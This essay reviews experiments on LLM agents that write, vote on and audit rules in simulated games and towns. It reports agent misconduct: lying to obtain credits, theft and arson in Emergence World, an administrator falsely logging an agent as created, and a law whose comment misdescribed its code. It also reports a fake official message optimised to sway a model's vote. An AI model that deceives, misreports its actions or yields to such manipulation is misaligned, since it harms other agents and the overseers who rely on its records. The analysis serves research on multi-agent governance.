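| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved code falls from first place to last. Its top rule is to contribute ten tokens every round, and the agents keep obeying it when it makes them all poorer, even though no program forces them to. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a fixed code is brittle, while rules set by deliberation track the incentives that agents face.

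The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Agents with no code also did better as the multiplier fell, and they gained more than the deliberating agents (0.181 against 0.156). Deliberation's lead over them shrank from 0.048 to 0.023. The main text reports this lead as significant at p < 0.025 for every multiplier, but the appendix gives p = 0.037 for a multiplier of 0.75, which would not be significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons.

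The way the score works explains much of the pattern. In public goods, productivity is the agents' average wealth divided by what they would have earned by contributing everything and all surviving, which is 10m tokens a round for a multiplier of m. Removed agents stop earning, so the six play only 75% of the possible rounds between them. If they contribute a share x of their tokens and nobody punishes, productivity is

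P = 0.75 × ((1 − x)/m + x).

When everyone contributes everything, x is 1 and P is 0.75 whatever the multiplier. With two survivors, the score is then always 0.475. The evolved code's scores therefore stayed steady because of how the measure is defined, even though its agents' income halved. When nobody contributes, the score is 0.35 at a multiplier of 1.5 and 0.6 at 0.75. A group that contributes little will therefore seem to adapt when the multiplier falls, even if its behaviour doesn't change.

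At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions don't change average wealth, but deliberation still led by 0.043. The lead must come from punishment, which destroys four tokens for every one spent. The appendix captions list harm as zero in every public goods run, but the printed scores and productivity are consistent only if agents punished one another. Working backwards from those figures gives rough estimates of how the agents used their tokens.

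| Multiplier | Contributed, no code | Contributed, deliberated | Spent on punishment, no code | Spent on punishment, deliberated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 14% | 34% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.0 | unknown | unknown | 3% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 35% | 4% | 1% |

If these estimates are right, the agents without a code adapted by almost ceasing to contribute when contributions destroyed wealth. The deliberating agents contributed about a third of their tokens whether this created wealth or destroyed it, perhaps because their rules required it. Of the 30 deliberated codes in the main comparison, 27 set some kind of minimum contribution. If the deliberating agents had behaved the same way at both multipliers, their score would have risen from 0.380 to about 0.53, which is close to their actual score. They still scored higher than the agents without a code at the 0.75 multiplier because they punished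 less.

Deliberation may therefore have helped agents avoid conflict rather than adjust to a new environment. The estimates come from rounded figures, and checking the logs of individual rounds would show whether this explanation is right.

The evolved code's failure doesn't show that every fixed code would fail. A rule such as "contribute ten tokens if the multiplier is above one, and nothing otherwise" would do well at both 1.5 and 0.75 without any vote. A catch limit that depends on how fast the fish breed works the same way. The search tested codes only at a multiplier of 1.5, where adding the condition could not improve the score. A search that scored each code at several multipliers might have found such a rule, but a comparison between a code from that kind of search and rules that agents revise is still missing. To show whether revision has an advantage, the comparison would have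 to include changes that nobody thought to include in the search.

### The missing punishment rule

The evolved code for public goods has only three rules. Agents must contribute ten tokens, spend one token on punishing a player who gave less than ten, and announce each round that they will contribute in full. None of the 30 deliberated codes in the main comparison includes an instruction to spend tokens on punishing other agents. Niranjani and colleagues call this their strongest qualitative finding. They suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members, and that this reluctance doesn't affect a search run from outside the group. They think this difference between the codes accounts for much of the gap in scores.

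The finding comes from a keyword search of the rules that agents adopted, so it doesn't rule out failed proposals for punishment. Only the ten public goods runs had an action for punishing, although agents in gridworld could attack and steal.

The agents were willing to legislate sanctions in general. Penalties appear in roughly half of the deliberated codes according to the appendix's text, but in 29 out of 30 according to its table. For example, one gridworld code cuts an agent's share of resources by 5% if it contributes too little. But the codes lack a penalty that members pay for and carry out themselves. The agents legislated as if a government would collect the fines, though the game didn't provide one.

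Several other explanations seem at least as good as reluctance. The Overseer removes the poorest agent, so a duty to spend tokens on punishment could lead to the removal of an agent that obeys it. An agent could oppose such a rule out of self-interest. The prompts also differed. The search prompt lists the punishment action and its price, while the printed prompt for proposing amendments omits the action, though agents do read about it during play.

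Language models may also prefer rewards to punishments whether or not they are making laws. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of seven LLM agents a choice between an institution with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. The people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The agents' ratio of punishments to rewards was below one for all nine models and settings, and 0.00 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may differ. The preference can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in public goods evidently punished one another, most of all when they had no code.

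In Rehm's fishery, the agents readily proposed harsh laws. Laws that would remove a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed. This suggests that the vote was the obstacle. The keyword search in *Internal vs. External* would have missed this kind of failure.

It is also unclear whether the missing rule matters. Under the evolved code, agents spent almost nothing on punishment because nearly everyone contributed in full. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, or they may just have followed the first rule. Nobody tested this by running the evolved code without its punishment rule, though it would be easy to do.

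Another experiment supports the simpler explanation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and LLM agents in a public goods game with and without punishment. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but LLM agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. An instruction to contribute ten tokens may raise such agents' contributions more than the threat of punishment does.

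### An evolved code that agents can amend

Niranjani and colleagues propose, but did not test, a hybrid in which a search supplies the first code and the agents amend it as conditions change. Under this hybrid, agents at a multiplier of 0.75 could vote to repeal the rule that was making them poorer. But they might not see the need to, since the deliberating agents kept contributing a third of their tokens under rules they made themselves. They might also repeal a good rule before its benefits appeared, as participants in the human experiments could have done with sanctions.

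No published experiment seems to have tested the hybrid since. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), kept the search but dropped the voting. It divided six agents into two rival factions, each with its own code, and used a search to revise the codes in turn. The codes changed only between games.

In the follow-up's larger version of the building game, the evolved code from the first study stayed ahead of its opponents through 30 rounds of a search for a code that would beat it. So a fixed code can cope with some changes, at least with hostile neighbours of this kind. The follow-up also searched for codes that only harm the other side. That search got worse results as it went on when it judged each candidate on two games, but succeeded when it used five. The searches in *Internal vs. External*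 used only one game per candidate, so they may have missed better codes.

The system most similar to the hybrid is designed for teams of agents that do office and research tasks. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) lets agents revise their team's constitution (its shared rules), roles and prompts. After each batch of tasks, the old and revised teams attempt the same 20 test problems. If the revised team does clearly worse, for example by solving eight or fewer when the old team solved ten, the system undoes the revision.

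This test needs only 20 problems, but it is imprecise. Suppose the old team solves ten of them, and its true success rate is 50%. If a revision leaves that rate unchanged, the system has a 25% chance of undoing it. A revision that lowers the rate to 40% has a 40% chance of being kept. Hwang and colleagues accept these errors because they want to block only clear harm and leave other decisions to the team.

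The power to revise rarely helped teams by itself. Teams seldom improved when any member's proposal took effect unless it failed the test and members kept no notes on one another. Some teams improved a great deal when members reviewed proposals together or a chairman decided, and the best of them scored 25 percentage points higher than a strong agent that had improved on its own. Which arrangement worked best depended on how capable the members were. This suggests that how a team decides on revisions matters as much as whether it is allowed to make them. But the teams changed their rules, roles and prompts all at once, so the gains can't be credited to the rules, and no team started with an evolved code.

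A direct test would give the same evolved code to two sets of groups and let only one set amend it. Each set would play some games in which the multiplier stays at 1.5 and others in which it drops halfway through. Comparing the two sets would show how much the power to amend hurts groups when the code is already good, as in the first kind of game, and how much it helps them when the code stops working well, as in the second.

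### Seven forms of government

If the best rules differ between situations, a society might gain by switching between whole systems of government. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical systems into ways of organising a team of LLM agents. In the simplest, such as the one based on China's Qin and Han dynasties, each agent finishes its part of a task and passes it to the next. The Tang dynasty version adds a reviewer that can send a plan back. In the version based on Edo Japan, several agents work in parallel under a coordinator, and in the Athenian version, seven agents vote on each proposal.

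Fei and colleagues used three models to test every form, as well as a single agent working alone. They took tasks from PinchBench, which has 23 short tasks such as drafting emails, and ClaweBench, which has 104 longer ones.

| Tasks | Model | Best form | Its score | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PinchBench | MiniMax M2.5 | Tang | 88.2% | 31.1% |
| PinchBench | Kimi K2.5 | Mongol | 67.3% | 21.7% |
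| PinchBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Edo | 87.7% | 63.8% |
| ClaweBench | MiniMax M2.5 | Qin-Han | 49.8% | 45.0% |
| ClaweBench | Kimi K2.5 | Soviet | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| ClaweBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qin-Han | 25.4% | 20.0% |

No form was best in every case. The Tang system came first with MiniMax on the short tasks and last with Gemini. With Kimi, its reviewer rejected some plans 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before the reviewer approved any plan. A review stage evidently helps only if the agents can satisfy the reviewer, and a designer may not know in advance whether they can.

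However, each team kept one form for the whole run, and Fei and colleagues leave switching during a run to future work. Their results show that the choice of form can matter a lot, but not that a team could recognise a bad choice and correct it in time.

A designer who used the Qin-Han form everywhere would average 51% across the six combinations of model and tasks, while one who picked the best form each time would average 62%. Almost all of that 11-point gain comes from the short tasks. On the longer ones, the Qin-Han form was within half a point of the best with every model. This rough estimate of the gain is probably too high, because each combination had only one run and the best of eight results will usually include some luck. A real society would also need time and effort to detect the problem, agree on a new form and learn to work under it.

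## What agents do when they write and vote on binding laws

*Project Sid* (2024), an early simulation by the company Altera, compared a constitution that agents could amend with one they could not. It placed 29 LLM agents in the game Minecraft. Twenty-five could vote and paid a 20% tax by putting items into community chests, three campaigned for or against the tax, and one managed the election. A quarter of the way through each 20-minute run, the agents gave feedback on the constitution. The election manager turned the feedback into amendments, the 25 taxpayers voted on them, and the amended constitution took effect at the halfway point.

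The agents followed this process to amend the constitution and adjust its laws. But they held only one round of voting, and Altera fixed the timetable, the voting procedure and the election manager's job, so the agents could not change how amendments were made. Nobody enforced the tax, and each configuration had only four runs. The experiment measured compliance with the rules, so the comparison with the frozen constitution can show whether agents change their behaviour to follow an amendment, but not whether the amendment makes anyone better off.

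### Legislators under a fixed charter

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a fuller political system, with ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The agents' personas included past traumas, hidden agendas and topics that could make them lose their composure. The simulation ran for ten legislative sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a severe water shortage in the ninth.

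The agents could pass policies, but the experimenters wrote the charter and put it into the prompts. Srinivasan and Patapati describe no procedure for agents to amend it. A minimal charter had basic, weakly enforced rules. A fuller one, modelled on Constitutional AI, had instructions for legislators and the executive to include minorities, state the trade-offs in their decisions and put public welfare first. In some runs, the mediator also summarised the arguments and proposed compromises.

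| Charter | Debate | Power-seeking score | Policies passed | Policy stability | Change in welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Free | 1.85 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Fuller | Free | 0.92 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Fuller | Mediated | 0.45 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, but the power-seeking score is a doubtful measure. A program calculates it by scanning speeches, bills and media reports for language such as a call to ban the minority party from a debate, so it can't detect power-seeking that is politely worded. The fuller charter also tells agents to include minorities, so a lower score may partly mean that they adopted the vocabulary of their prompts.

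All three rows use first-past-the-post elections, although the design also included proportional representation. No row combines the mediator with the minimal charter, so the mediator might work only alongside written principles, or might produce most of the effect without them. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they used few runs for each configuration. The results suggest that a fixed charter can change what agents write, but they offer no evidence on whether agents should be able to revise it.

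### Laws that run as code

In both of these simulations, votes changed text that the agents then read. In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the fishery, agents instead pass laws that run as code. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven tons a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good.

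A law goes through these steps:

1. After the harvest, the agents talk, and each may write one law as a short program in the language Python. The law can change catch limits, penalties, individual accounts, a common treasury or the list of active members.
2. A checker runs the law on a copy of the fishery. It rejects a law that creates resources from nothing or leaves an agent unable to catch enough to live, and the author gets two chances to repair it.
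3. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately, such as an agent's removal. They don't see the code.
4. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

The agents can revise these laws but not the majority requirement. They can still change who votes. After one agent had starved, a vote ended three to one, and expelling an agent also removes it from the game. Gafni saw this weakness in protecting only the voting rule.

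Rehm tested eight models, with five runs of each, in three kinds of lake. The table's last two columns give the share of the 40 runs that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving. Agents without laws could still talk to one another.

| Lake | Capacity in tons | Sustainable catch at the final capacity | Five agents need | No laws | Self-made laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ample | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
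| Tight | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the tight lake, all the agents could survive if they saved enough in the early rounds. In the fatal lake, saving couldn't keep them all alive, so they had to bring in resources from elsewhere, shrink the group or let someone starve. Expelled agents don't count as starved, so a society that expels four of its five members counts as a success if the last one lives to the end.

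The gain in the ample lake is promising but uncertain. With laws, 30 runs succeeded instead of 21, but the p-value of 0.035 rises to 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons of this kind. Four of the nine additional successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed every run without laws and succeeded in four of five with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. GPT-5.4 Nano improved by one run, but its agents never enacted a law in any of the three lakes, so its improvement must have come from chance or the discussion.

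The comparison also doesn't show how much the power to revise laws mattered. The societies with laws could have succeeded by adopting one good catch limit early and never changing it. Rehm had no control group with the same laws but no power to revise them, which would separate the two explanations.

### Laws the agents wrote and then rejected

Across the three lakes, the agents voted on 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. The pass rate depended heavily on what a proposal would do.

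| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Of the 701 removal laws that agents wrote across all conditions, 689 contain no agent's name. They use a general criterion, such as the size of an agent's catch, and a trial run before the vote shows which agents the law would remove. In the conditions without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when the trial run listed only other agents, but 19% of the time when it listed the law's author.

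Rehm concludes that the agents could write the laws that would save the group but couldn't pass them. This is partly right. In the fatal lake, 118 proposals would have removed at least one agent immediately, and only two passed. One of these produced the only success in 40 runs. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and passed three votes to two because three of those four voted for it. The comment in its code described a fair lottery, but the program sorted agents by how long they had been active.

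However, many of the rejected laws were bad. A full 56-ton lake can feed four agents indefinitely, so removing one agent would have been enough if the group acted before the stock fell. Yet 91 of the 118 proposals would have removed two or more. Agents at the ample lake made another 91 proposals to remove somebody, even though that lake could feed everyone. By rejecting nearly all of these proposals, voters often protected the group from unnecessary harm, as a majority requirement is supposed to do.

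The timing of removals probably mattered as well. All seven societies that removed their first member within three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. Rehm draws no strong conclusion from this, because the groups are small and societies that act early may be healthier to begin with.

### Naming the victim, or waiting

Removal laws passed more often when they would take effect only under some future condition. To find out why, Rehm took a conservation law one society had enacted and asked agents to vote on altered versions of it. The law sets low catch limits when the stock falls to a threshold, then removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than seven tons.

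Some copies had a threshold just above the current stock, so the removal would happen at once and the ballot named who would be removed. Others had a threshold of ten tons, so nothing would happen until the lake was nearly empty. The agents approved 8.3% of the immediate removals and 54.7% of the deferred ones.

A follow-up separated the two changes, since the first test had altered both the timing and the name. These are the approval rates:

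| When the removal takes effect | Ballot names the agent | Ballot doesn't name the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| If the stock falls to ten tons | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing affected approval more than naming did. Naming an agent mainly changed that agent's own vote. Approval of a deferred removal fell from 53.8% to 15.3% when the voter was named, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when another agent was named.

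The agents understood that the deferred law could remove someone. They mentioned the removal in two-thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes, and in 80% when they read the full code instead of a summary. Seeing the code made them less willing to pass either version, but they still approved 35.4% of the deferred removals, compared with 4.2% of the immediate ones.

The two versions are different decisions, although Rehm describes them as the same removal. A law that takes effect today is certain to expel someone, while a law that applies only below ten tons may never expel anyone. Of the 66 deferred removal laws that societies passed during actual play, only 24 were in runs that later removed a member. An agent could reasonably accept a small risk of removal in exchange for a rule that might save the lake.

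The result fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument about choosing rules under uncertainty. A society that wants a workable emergency rule should probably adopt it before the emergency, while nobody can tell who will lose. But agents may also accept a harsh law too easily because its harm lies in the future. The checker could reduce this risk by testing each law in several possible futures, including one where the lake is nearly empty, and showing voters all the results.

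### How a single note changed the vote

In another test, Rehm kept the law the same and changed one note in the voter's prompt. The law removed a single named agent, either the voter or another agent. Rehm collected 5,760 votes across the three kinds of lake.

With no note, agents in the fatal lake approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note that praised sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and one that told agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The note praising sacrifice also endorsed removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Even so, the swing shows how much operators could influence agents' votes by framing the task in their prompts.

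Another note was close to a constitutional limit. It said that removing an agent required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which existed in this case. Approval of removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5%, even though no program enforced these requirements. Approval fell less, to 39.6%, when a different note said that the removed agent would not survive.

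This result is encouraging for rules written in prose, because agents gave some weight to a higher rule that conflicted with a useful law. But more than a fifth of the votes supported a removal that plainly broke that rule. A designer who wants to guarantee due process should put the test in the checker, which could reject such a law before anyone votes.

Voters also depend on accurate information. In a small exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to remove an agent from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective was a fake official correction claiming that the lake was failing and that the agent had consented. It raised approval from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40. The test covers one model and a message optimised to deceive it, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary debate, but it shows how much a revision procedure can depend on who may issue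 official-looking statements.

### A dictator, more reasoning and a treasury

Rehm tried three changes in the fatal lake. In the first, one agent could enact any valid law alone, and the checker rejected any law that would remove this dictator. In the second, the models could reason at length before deciding. In the third, the treasury started with 100 tons, which agents could distribute only by passing a law. The last column shows the number of agents alive at the end divided by the number of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

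| Condition | Runs without starvation | Removal laws passed | Agents left per run that lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |

The vote may not have been the only obstacle. The dictator, which faced no vote, enacted every removal law it wrote, but its advantage over majority vote was not statistically significant (p = 0.062), and four of its six successes came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B. The dictator also passed fewer laws per run than the majority, 3.27 against 3.73, because one agent wrote them all. Testing a dictator with extended reasoning would show whether concentrated power helps when the ruler thinks harder.

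Extended reasoning led agents to pass 62% of their proposals, up from 24%. In all 11 successful runs, agents removed members. The runs that lasted kept about two members, although a healthy lake could have fed four. The treasury has the same success rate in the table, but ten of its 11 successful runs kept all five members.

The treasury also shows that a refusal to expel members can't fully explain the failures. Five agents need seven tons a round more than the fatal lake can supply at its final capacity. One hundred tons from the treasury would cover that gap for 14 rounds, two more than the game lasts. A society that kept the lake full and passed one suitable transfer law could therefore have saved everyone, yet 29 of the 40 runs failed. The agents proposed 488 welfare laws and passed 110.

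Some of those laws contained mistakes that the trial run missed. One society enacted a law that paid poor agents but didn't take the money out of the treasury. The law passed its trial because no agent was poor enough to qualify at the time. Whenever an agent did qualify, the checker would cancel the payment because it created resources from nothing. This suggests that the quality of the laws limited these societies at least as much as their willingness to pass them.

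### A constitution that includes its own amendment rule

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), agents can amend a document that includes the rule for amending it. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for activities such as research, blogging, voting and arson. They spend credits on energy and die if their energy runs out.

The town starts with a constitution of five articles. Under Article 1, the constitution is not final, and a proposal passes when 70% of all agents vote for it. The proposer counts as a yes vote. An additional LLM agent, the Town Hall Administrator, carries out proposals that pass, which can amend the constitution, create or remove an agent, add a tool or change the simulation's parameters.

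The constitution therefore allowed agents to change the 70% threshold by a 70% vote. Every other proposal needed the same share of votes, so the constitution had no entrenchment in Ghoroghi's sense. Akkil and colleagues report no change to the threshold, and they don't explain whether the software that counted votes would have followed an amended Article 1. Nobody has shown that agents could have changed the threshold in practice.

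The threshold can also become stricter without an amendment if agents die. With ten agents, a proposal needs seven votes, so it can pass with three opposed. If only three voters remain, as happened in one world, two votes are just 67%, so a proposal needs unanimous support when the survivors most need to act.

Akkil and colleagues built five worlds that differed only in which models ran the agents. In the one mixed world, Gemini ran three agents, Grok ran three, Claude ran two and GPT-5-mini ran two.

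| World | Votes in favour | Articles added | Recorded violations | Survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 32 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55–85% | 12 | 5.3% of actions | 10 |
| Mixed | Near 55% | 15 | 237 in total | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High, on few proposals | 0 | 4.6% of actions | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes cast | 0 | 0.4% of actions | 0 |

The violations include assault, theft and arson. The town's rules prohibited all three, but the software let agents commit them because Akkil and colleagues wanted to see what the agents would do. The Town Hall's decisions were binding, while the criminal law consisted of warnings in the prompt and tool descriptions.

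### What one run per world can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times but don't say how many, and they report figures from one representative run. They say the broad outcome of each world was the same every time, and they make no statistical claims about the models. One detailed run is enough to prove that an outcome is possible. Under the same constitution, ten agents survived in one world and none in another, so a good constitution doesn't guarantee a good result.

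A single run can't show how likely each outcome is. A world that collapses half the time would look either safe or doomed after one run. The ten agents aren't ten independent observations either, because one early theft can affect how all of them behave for two weeks. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. An agent called Flora started 56 fires according to one passage, but 28 according to a table.

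The five worlds also do not show whether amending the constitution helped, because none of them had a constitution that couldn't be amended. The Claude world added the most articles and had no recorded violations, but the Gemini world added 12 and its violations rose throughout the run. The agents in the GPT-5-mini world committed few violations and passed no laws, and all of them died. Legislation may make a society peaceful, but it is just as plausible that a peaceful society has time to legislate.

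An amendment can also have no effect, so the number of articles added measures legislative activity but not how the society lives. The survivors of the mixed world passed a proposal for a new agent called Lux, and the administrator marked it as implemented. The survivors prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. In the Claude world, agents adopted a standard on the first day that required public research claims to be testable. That world then had the most confirmed deception of the five, with 18 cases in which agents falsely claimed to have no credits, usually when asking others for some. (One lie told to five agents counts as five cases.)

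Results from the mixed world suggest that agents' obedience to the same rules may depend on their neighbours. Violations made up 0.4% of Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6% in a Grok-only world. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations among other Claude agents, but in the mixed world it threatened Flora and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. With two or three agents per model and one reported run, these results don't establish how much mixed populations change behaviour, but they are a reason to test such populations before deploying them.

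### Agreement or conformity

In the Claude world, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and only about seven votes were against. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but add that the high turnout suggests real engagement.

The town's voting rule makes 98% approval look more impressive than it is. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides the proposer support it, so the other three may never vote. If those three opposed every proposal but didn't vote, each proposal would still pass six to none, and the record would show 100% approval. The nine eligible voters could have cast 522 votes on the 58 proposals, but about 190 of those were never cast. Some would have come from supporters whose votes weren't needed, and others perhaps from opponents who didn't bother to vote.

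An average also can't show whether the agents judged independently. The seven votes against might be little more than noise if they were spread over seven proposals, but if several fell on one bad proposal, they would suggest that the agents could recognise it.

The agents' votes may reflect conformity. All ten agents ran on one model, which makes correlated votes likely. On the first day they ratified 12 measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a system of reputation scores, and by the second day every proposal so far had passed. Ten people with different jobs would probably have argued longer about a tax. The proposals all passed even though the agents had been instructed not to vote for everything and the constitution required independent judgement.

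But copies of a model don't approve everything in every setting. In Rehm's fishery, groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed only 17% of their 543 proposals. The town and the fishery used different versions of the model, and agents have more to fight over when fish can run out than they do in a reputation system. Identical agents can also reject a proposal in unison, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that they think independently. Still, the contrast suggests that the town's 98% approval reflects its agenda and incentives as well as the model. Agents in the town gain influence when their proposals pass, so they have a reason to propose popular measures and seek support before the vote.

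The mixed world's agents ran on four models, but its approval rate of around 55% doesn't show whether mixing models made them vote against each other's proposals. Some of the agents were also robbing one another and burning buildings, which alone could have led them to vote that way.

Conformity seems a slightly better explanation for the first day's laws. To run the test for copying in this town, Akkil and colleagues could plant a proposal for a tax that would leave several agents without enough credits to recharge. They would also need to keep every ballot open until all ten agents had voted.

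## Whether changes of rule can be audited

Anyone who relied on the administrator's records in Emergence World would have counted Lux, the agent that never appeared, as a resident. Auditability is how far an outsider can establish which rule applied, who changed it, why, and with what effect. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), a system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for people to hold it accountable. For a change of rule, that evidence has to answer four questions:

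1. Which version of the rules applied?
2. Who changed it, and by what procedure?
3. Did those who approved the change understand it?
4. Did the agents then follow the rule?

Suppose the village that depends on the lake hires an auditor. The fishery's operator claims that the agents lawfully cut the catch limit from ten tons to six after the first month, and that all five kept to it in the second. The auditor receives this log:

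| Entry | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Version 1 of the rules takes effect: a limit of ten tons, which three votes can change |
| 2 | Month 1: the lake holds 80 tons and each agent catches ten |
| 3 | Agent 1 proposes a limit of six tons, because the lake will hold 60 next month |
| 4 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 vote for the proposal; agents 4 and 5 vote against |
| 5 | Version 2 takes effect: a limit of six tons |
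| 6 | Month 2: the lake holds 60 tons and each agent catches six |

### The version and the vote

A catch of eight tons in month 2 would be legal under version 1 but not under version 2, so the auditor has to know which version was in force. If the rules are machine-readable, a program can look up the limit for any month. Because someone could edit the text without changing the version number, the log should also store a cryptographic digest, a short string that a program calculates from the text. Changing the limit from six to eight would change the digest, and finding another text with the same digest is practically impossible. If the digest of the rulebook on file matches the one stored with entry 5, the rulebook has the same text as the version logged there, though this doesn't show that the agents adopted it lawfully.

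To check that a change of rule was valid, the auditor needs the revision rule that applied at the time of the vote. Version 1 of the rule required three votes, and entry 4 contains three. The auditor can also replay the change by running the recorded inputs through the program again. Given a limit of ten, a proposal of six and a vote of three to two, the revision rule returns six, as entry 5 records. This proves that the result follows from the recorded votes, but the votes could be false. Agents can sign their votes with secret keys to prevent forgery, but if an owner rewrites an agent's prompt just before the vote, the signature will still be valid.

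The log also needs protection. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones. A hash chain makes tampering visible by giving each entry a digest that depends on the previous one:

d(n) = H(d(n−1), e(n)),

where e(n) is the nth entry and H is the function that calculates digests. If someone changes agent 4's vote in entry 4, the digests of entries 4, 5 and 6 no longer match. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that recalculates such a chain and reports the first mismatch. It repeats only the calculation of the digests, so it can't tell whether the recorded events happened.

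Agents may reveal their owners' secrets when they debate a rule. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an operator can erase the private content of old entries without breaking the chain, because the chain depends on a digest of that content rather than the content itself. An auditor can still prove that a decision was made and what its outcome was, but can't read the erased content.

### What a valid chain can hide

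Whoever controls the whole log can change entry 4 and recalculate every digest after it. The operator could also delete entry 6, because the first five entries form a valid chain by themselves. The design in *BioFirewall* (2026) has both weaknesses if the same party runs the log and the program that checks it. The remedy is to give the latest digest and the number of entries to someone else, such as the villagers. Entries added since the last handover remain unprotected, as *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) points out, so the fishery should hand over a new digest right after each vote.

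An older method by Schneier and Kelsey, described in *VCT* (2026), keeps changing the key that protects log entries, so someone who breaks into the computer today can't secretly alter yesterday's log. An operator who has held every key from the start still can. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a related criticism of Amazon's CloudTrail service, which protects logs with digests but requires users to trust Amazon, a problem if Amazon is a party to a dispute.

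A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the fishery, suppose every agent caught six tons in one history. The other history is the same, except that agent 4 landed two more tons that the program never logged. The logs are identical, so no method that uses only the log can determine which history is true.

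Zhao also reports a test from a preprint called *Hearsay*, in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the records that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test is small, but the result fits the argument. A hash chain can only reveal changes made after an entry is written, not that the entry was incomplete or false from the start.

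### What the voters understood

Zhao's main example, made up for teaching, is a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no approval covering the recipient and attachment. The example shows why someone other than the agent should record an approval, and why the record should specify what the person approved.

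The same applies to votes. If agent 3 voted for "a lower limit", the auditor can't assume that it voted for six tons. Each ballot should include the digest of the exact text or code that would take effect. The auditor could then prove that nobody switched the law after the vote, but not that the voters understood it. In Rehm's fishery, many voters approved deferred expulsions even when they saw the full code. It helps to write rules in plain language, like the easily read codes that Kumar and colleagues evolved, but voters can still miss a rule's consequences.

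The fishery could test this by asking voters, before they vote, to predict what a law would do. For the faulty law, which was supposed to limit each agent to a tenth of the current stock but used last month's figure, the question could be how much an agent may catch when the lake has fallen from 40 tons to 20 in a month. A voter who trusts the English sentence will answer two tons, but the code allows four. If the log includes the answers, the auditor can see that the voters expected a different law from the one they approved. Correct answers would show only that the voters understood the cases in the test.

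The stated reasons need checking too. *PatchBoard* (2026) describes a system that checks the format of every change agents make to shared data. The paper warns that such checks may create false confidence, because a correctly formatted change can still be factually wrong. An agent's stated reason may also not be what determined its vote.

### Checking the catches against the lake

The last part of the operator's claim is that every agent kept to six tons in month 2. Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim. It is contradicted if the records prove a single violation. It is supported only if every relevant action complied and there is evidence that the records cover them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. It is therefore much easier to prove that agents broke a rule than that they all followed it.

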